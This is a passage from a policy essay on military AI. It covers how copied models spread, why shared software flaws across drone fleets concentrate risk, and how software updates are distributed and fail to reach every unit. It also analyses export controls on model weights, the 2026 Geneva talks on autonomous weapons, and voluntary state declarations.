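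A short lead can be a reason to hurry. A three-week review would use up about a sixth of a four-month lead, and a commander might reasonably object to that in a war. But a short lead also limits what a state gains by skipping the review, since a rival may soon have a comparable model anyway. And the state loses three weeks of advantage to the review only if everything else is ready, which it often isn't in a large military system.

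### What a copy leaves out

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, set out his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how far armed forces must reorganize to use it. Aircraft carriers spread slowly because they are expensive and require extensive reorganization. Copying makes software much cheaper, but it does little to help a military reorganize its headquarters.

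In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reached a related conclusion, that weapons have become too complex to reproduce from stolen plans alone. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships within a few years, whereas China struggled to imitate the American F-22 fighter despite extensive spying. Their argument applies better to the system around an AI model than to the model on its own. A blueprint omits much of the skill needed to build a jet engine, but a copied weights file performs exactly as the original does on the same hardware.

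One obstacle to copying military AI is the data it needs. Recorded Future (2025) reports that a Chinese state defence institute, in a December 2024 patent application, proposed training a military model on five kinds of intelligence, including satellite images and reports from human agents. Downloading an open model provides neither that material nor Ukraine's millions of labelled frames from combat flights. A buyer of Maven would also need its own intelligence about where things are, and the Minab strike showed how dangerous such software becomes when that intelligence is wrong.

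Chips and sensors cannot be copied the way software can, either. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds evidence that the PLA is still seeking advanced American-designed chips, which export controls are meant to deny it. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the performance of leading models within a year, so a lack of advanced chips hinders a small user less over time. It remains a large obstacle for a military that wants to serve thousands of officers at once. Software that compares satellite photographs also needs satellites, or a company willing to sell the images.

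Somebody then has to connect the model to radios, databases and weapons. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Of those organisations, 1,222 won only one contract. The PLA can evidently draw on many suppliers, but making their products work together is a large task, and a free model removes only part of it. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA were still the leading suppliers.

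Trained staff may be the slowest part to acquire. Even the United States, which built Maven, has been short of people trained in targeting.

The war in Ukraine is the main evidence against this view, since even cheap Russian drones now run recognition software. WannaCry also appeared only four weeks after EternalBlue leaked. But its makers needed no satellites or trained crews, because the computers they attacked were already connected to the internet.

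Tools that need only ordinary hardware and little organization seem to spread easily by copying. A system that finds and checks targets across a whole country seems much harder to spread this way. This may be bad for civilians, because an armed force can copy the part that proposes targets in an afternoon but may need years to train the analysts and lawyers who should check them. It could start using the software long before it can review the targets.

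### One flaw in 10,000 drones

A copy also contains the original's mistakes. Suppose a military has 10,000 drones, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a mission because of its own faults, such as a loose cable or a bad battery. On average:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 failures

Chance would usually keep the number between about 80 and 120. A commander can plan for this by sending a few extra drones.

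Suppose instead that all 10,000 run the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that conditions on the day will trigger a flaw in it. The average is still 100 failures, but in 99 cases out of 100 no drone fails, and in the remaining case all 10,000 do. If the flaw makes them crash, the military loses its drones on the day it needs them. If it makes them mistake buses for troop carriers, they could attack civilians thousands of times before anyone notices the pattern.

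Real fleets have both kinds of fault, and conditions would rarely be identical for every drone. But an enemy with a captured copy can make a shared failure more likely, because its engineers can take their time finding the flaw and then trigger it on purpose. The original 1 per cent would then no longer be a useful estimate of the risk.

Shared flaws are also harder to find by testing. If 300 drones each have a separate 1 per cent chance of failing, a test of all 300 will reveal at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time. If they share their software and the testers fly them on the same clear day over the same field, they may all pass, and the testers will learn little more about the software than they would from one flight. They would learn more by flying ten drones in snow, smoke, city streets and other conditions that the training data may not have covered. Accepting one test record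 everywhere has the same weakness, because any gap in the original test is repeated in every unit's review.

Using several kinds of software limits the damage from a single flaw. If the military divided its fleet into five groups of 2,000 drones, each with different software and its own 1 per cent risk of failure, the chance of at least one group failing would rise to about 5 per cent. But a single flaw would disable only 2,000 drones, and losing all 10,000 at once would be extremely unlikely. The military would, however, have to test, review and update five programs instead of one.

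The five programs would also have to be truly different, since products with different names can have the same base. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's national model Sea-Lion is built on Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. These models are not weapons, and further training may remove a flaw in the base. But a military that bought from five suppliers could still have the same flaw in all five products without knowing it.

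### Copying the fix

A correction can be copied as easily as a flaw. If engineers find out why a drone mistakes buses for troop carriers, they can repair the software once and send the new version to all 10,000 drones. Correcting the habits of 10,000 human operators would take much longer. Shared software may therefore be safer in the long run, if someone notices the error early and can update every copy.

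The last condition often fails, as it did with EternalBlue. Microsoft's fix was available two months before WannaCry, yet many users had not installed it, and millions of computers were still vulnerable in late 2018. A military can order its units to update, but some drones will be in storage, on loan to allies or at the front without a connection. Before giving that order, it has to know which systems contain the faulty model. The Pentagon's new instruction helps a little, because it requires developers to record the models, versions and important datasets they use to generate or test software. Nobody can force people who have downloaded an open-weight model to update it, and AISI points out that the developer can never withdraw it.

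Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. In a report of 29 October 2026, Epoch described how GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An enemy who captured an updated drone could compare its software with an older copy, work out what had changed and attack the drones that still lacked the fix.

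This is a good reason to install a correction quickly, but a rushed correction can itself cause a shared failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A military could reduce this risk by sending each update to a few dozen drones first, repeating the original tests on them and keeping the old version ready. That might take a day or two, which is usually acceptable. If people are already dying because of the flaw, commanders can ground the drones while the engineers work.

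## Export controls and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Arms control has often depended on counting. Under the INF Treaty, which delayed the armed Predator in 2000, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side sent inspectors to check the other's work. Inspectors could confirm that a missile had been destroyed by examining its remains, but they could not confirm that a model's weights had been deleted, because the owner might have kept another copy.

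Governments have tried to limit military AI. The United States issued a rule on exporting AI model weights but dropped it before companies had to comply. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to draft a text by 2028, which may or may not be binding.

### Why software escapes the usual controls

A state can make 10,000 more copies of a targeting model without a factory, a shipment or an order for materials, the signs that inspectors look for. It could declare how many copies it had, but nobody could check the number, which could change a minute later.

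Export controls also have a gap for published software. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their controls, does not cover software in the public domain, and American rules exclude most published software. The exemption protects ordinary research, and a licence requirement would do little to keep a file from a country where anyone can download it. But a company that needs a licence to sell a model to a foreign army might not need one to publish the same model, which any army could then download.

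Physically inspecting the weapon does not help much either, because autonomous and semi-autonomous versions of the hypothetical radar-hunting drone could have the same body and sensor.

### American controls on weights

The American attempt to control exports of model weights directly lasted four months. On 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 allied and partner countries. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one.

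The threshold was very high. If an AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, training such a model on a single chip would take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

One chip would need almost 8,000 years to train a model at the rule's threshold, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to do it in 100 days. Few companies can do this, so the rule would have been fairly easy to administer. But software that only recognizes vehicles is far smaller. If it took 10^20 operations to train, one chip could finish in three days. The rule would have covered some models that summarize intelligence in a headquarters, but not those that steer a cheap drone.

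The exemption for weaker closed models would also have narrowed the rule's coverage over time. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so a closed model might have needed a licence for less than a year before a foreign developer published a better open model.

Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. No replacement control on weights appears to be in force in late 2026.

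Some older controls still apply. Software written specially for a weapon falls under American arms-export rules, but a general model that an army downloads and adapts usually does not. On the day it announced the withdrawal, the department warned companies that they might need a licence to supply chips or computing power if they knew a customer would train models for military intelligence in countries such as China. That control depends on the seller knowing the customer's purpose, which a front company will not disclose.

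### What someone could check instead

Chips are the easiest part of military AI to control because they are physical objects and few factories can make the best ones. A shortage of them limits how many large models a military can train and how many officers can use them at once. It does little to limit small drones like those that attacked Zaporizhzhia, which run on cheap computers. The United States has also loosened its chip controls. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China case by case.

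Complete weapons are countable too, and inspectors could check their software with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, which changes if the file is altered. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and 50 of them carry a forbidden version. Inspectors who checked 50 drones at random would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one. Those odds would deter a state from hiding forbidden missiles, but it could load the permitted software onto every drone before the visit and switch back the same evening. Chips that run only approved software would make this harder, but the state would have years to tamper with them.

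Someone must also determine what the permitted version does, which requires its source code or long tests. Few states would let a rival see the code or run the tests, because a rival that knows how a drone recognizes tanks can disguise its own more easily. At the September session in Geneva, Türkiye said that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

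Test records are more practical, at least between a government and the people it already answers to. A parliamentary committee or an ally buying a drone could ask for the results for the exact software version in service, identified by its hash, including where the tests took place and how often the software marked civilian vehicles as targets. The records would not show whether troops used the drone only under the conditions in which it was tested.

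For decision support, a log of human decisions may be the most useful evidence. It could record when an officer opened a file, how old the intelligence was, which warnings appeared and how long the officer took to approve the target. Such a log would do much to settle whether Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on a name, or whether American staff dismissed alerts before the strike on the Minab school. To expose tampering, each entry can include a hash of the one before it, and the military can lodge the latest hash with an outside body every day without revealing secrets. But an officer could leave a file open without reading it, and the log would still suggest a careful review. If a drone picks its own target, there is no human decision to record after launch, so the log would have to cover the order that sent it.

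Rules on conduct don't depend on knowing who has which file. ICRC (2026), a working paper for the Geneva talks, proposes banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature." A tank or an air-defence radar qualifies, but a petrol station does not, even when an army uses it. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone in Zaporizhzhia, the restriction on targets would have forbidden that attack regardless of who bought petrol there. Investigators would still have to prove, after people had died, that the software chose the target.

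### The September text

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held 30 days of formal meetings to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

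The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) would forbid the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control," with limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Under the draft, states should review a weapon's legality, test it realistically and guard against automation bias. They should also review it again after any modification that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets, a provision that would cover many of the software updates in Ukraine.

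The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September. It also agreed on a description of the weapons. According to the chair's explanation in the United Nations transcript, the description depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its main purpose. It also covers systems for which people choose only a class of targets and the software decides which members to attack. The radar-hunting drone would therefore count as autonomous. Two drones that differ only in a setting might both count. This is an improvement on the Pentagon's directive, under which the intended use can decide whether a weapon needs senior review. It remains unclear whether a drone is "capable" of something that its operators have locked or that an upcoming update will add.

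The talks reached consensus on a weaker text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report of 26 September that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists wording on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the losses. At a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. He did not name them, but his account fits the Post's.

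The chair must have added some of the deleted wording after the December draft, which contains neither a duty to verify targets nor the words "predictable" and "reliable." Removing these additions partly returned the text to its earlier state. The loss of the clause on modifications may matter more, because states agreed on a text about software-driven weapons without settling what happens when the software changes. France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the American delegate said the group had needed more time to settle when and how to review modifications.

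Neither government appears to have explained the deletions in detail. A duty to check every target would probably have ruled out drones that keep seeking targets after jamming cuts their radio link. It would also have gone beyond Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to select each target. The objection to requiring predictable and reliable systems is harder to understand, since the directive requires realistic tests. American officials may accept such a standard as a policy they can waive but resist it as an international commitment.

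### What each side wants

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. Its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. He also said each state should choose its own form of human control, but that arrangement would leave almost nothing to verify.

The United States also prefers non-binding guidance, for somewhat different reasons. In Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023), American officials called a ban premature and too narrow, and preferred voluntary best practices for every military use of AI. The objection about narrowness still holds, because the description agreed in September covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a person, which leaves out Lavender and Maven. In September 2026 the American delegate asked for several more years of expert work,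 specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges on what states do in practice. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that Washington had made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries, asking them to back its position on the draft.

The states seeking a treaty think this work has gone on long enough. Before the November conference, seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting formal negotiations. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the open questions and that differing national interpretations would undermine the law. Panama doubted that more meetings of the same kind were worth paying for and suggested limiting them to five days a year if they continued.

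Counts of the states that support new rules on autonomous weapons vary with the question. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations at the September session. Khaama Press, relying on Reuters, put the number supporting binding rules in November at around 100. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The Red Cross reads the resolution as a call to negotiate an "instrument", a word that does not commit those states to binding rules.

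Many governments sit between the camps. India wants more time for deliberation and warns against stigmatizing new technology. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, lists France among the opponents of binding law, but also says that European states supported a new protocol or were open to one. In September, France's delegate partly clarified its position, saying that the next mandate could be one for negotiations but that France would work for any mandate that could win consensus.

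The Red Cross objects to autonomous weapons partly on moral grounds. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds opposes letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions and says nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026). These objections would apply even to a drone that made fewer mistakes than a soldier, so they do not persuade governments that judge weapons by results. Campaigners worry more that the weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KIOS that criminal groups and individuals could buy or build them. A treaty between states would restrain such groups only indirectly, by limiting what armies buy, lose and sell.

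### The compromise of 21 November

The review conference opened on 16 November and spent much of its first day on procedure. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to continue informally, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. On Thursday the Russian delegation demanded changes to passages of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. The Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year, while the United States proposed five years to discuss optional guidelines. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 thought the Americans were seeking consensus but the Russians were not.

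The parties agreed on a two-year mandate at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. Under it, experts are to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could include a binding protocol, according to A News. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate," the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak.

The same conference made a similar choice in 2021, when it asked experts to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed that result mainly on Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The new mandate is better because it names an instrument and a deadline, and the experts start with an agreed text. But the states that resisted a treaty in 2021 can still block one in 2028.

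Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and urged states to start work on Monday, though she conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty (AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). Campaigners quoted in the same report called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions seem fair. If the conference had failed, the experts would have had no mandate to build on a text that Russia, China and the United States had all accepted. But two more years is a long time for weapons whose software changes in days.

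Treaty supporters could leave the CCW and write an agreement among themselves, as other states did with landmines and cluster munitions. That would remove the veto and probably produce stricter rules. South Africa, which wants negotiations, and South Korea both warned in September that separate processes would split the effort. Their concern is reasonable, because a treaty without the main producers would mostly bind states that are not about to field such weapons. Such a treaty might still make the weapons harder to export and to defend in public. For now the better course is probably to use the two years and prepare an outside treaty in case the talks fail, since the threat of one gives reluctant states a reason to compromise.

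### The voluntary declarations

Two other sets of commitments cover military AI as a whole, including the decision support that the Geneva text omits. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Its endorsers say that states should take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel to avoid automation bias, test systems throughout their service life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

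These measures are sensible, and several closely address the failures at Minab and in Gaza. But each is worded as a "should," no body checks compliance, and the declaration does not specify how long a review must take or who may skip it. The United States used Maven in Iran while the declaration was in place.

The Netherlands started the second process, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. SIPRI notes that the third was delayed from September 2025 to February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending that summit, in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed the final text. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine were among them, but the United States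 and China were not.

The A Coruña text affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing, training and the exchange of information on national oversight. It resembles the Political Declaration in substance, so the United States probably refused to sign it less because of its content than because the government no longer wanted to sign such documents. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an August commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says that both powers are abandoning initiatives meant to restrain AI in war. In Geneva, the United States objected that a treaty on autonomous weapons is too narrow, an objection that would carry more weight if it had signed the broader text in Spain.

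### Whether any of this would bind a hurried decision

At present, none of these texts would stop a government from using a new system immediately. The declarations are voluntary. One paragraph of the September elements says that states "must" conduct legal reviews, but Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that this only restates each state's existing duties. Türkiye, like the United States and Israel, is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Russia and Ukraine are parties, so Article 36 of the protocol already requires them to conduct reviews, and the new text adds little.

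A binding protocol would change this only for states that accepted it. Parties to the CCW join each protocol separately, so Russia could allow one to be adopted in 2028 and then not join it. A protocol also enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents to it. Even if 20 states consented on the day of its adoption in November 2028, it would not bind any state before May 2029.

For states that joined, a protocol would be harder to set aside quickly than any national rule described so far. The Pentagon can waive its directive in an emergency, and Israel's military changed its limits on civilian deaths in an afternoon. But a party that wants to leave the CCW or one of its protocols must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. An army in a hurry could therefore not lawfully suspend the rule, though it could still break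 it. A government that expected a war could also leave before it began. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines between December 2025 and February 2026, while they were at peace.
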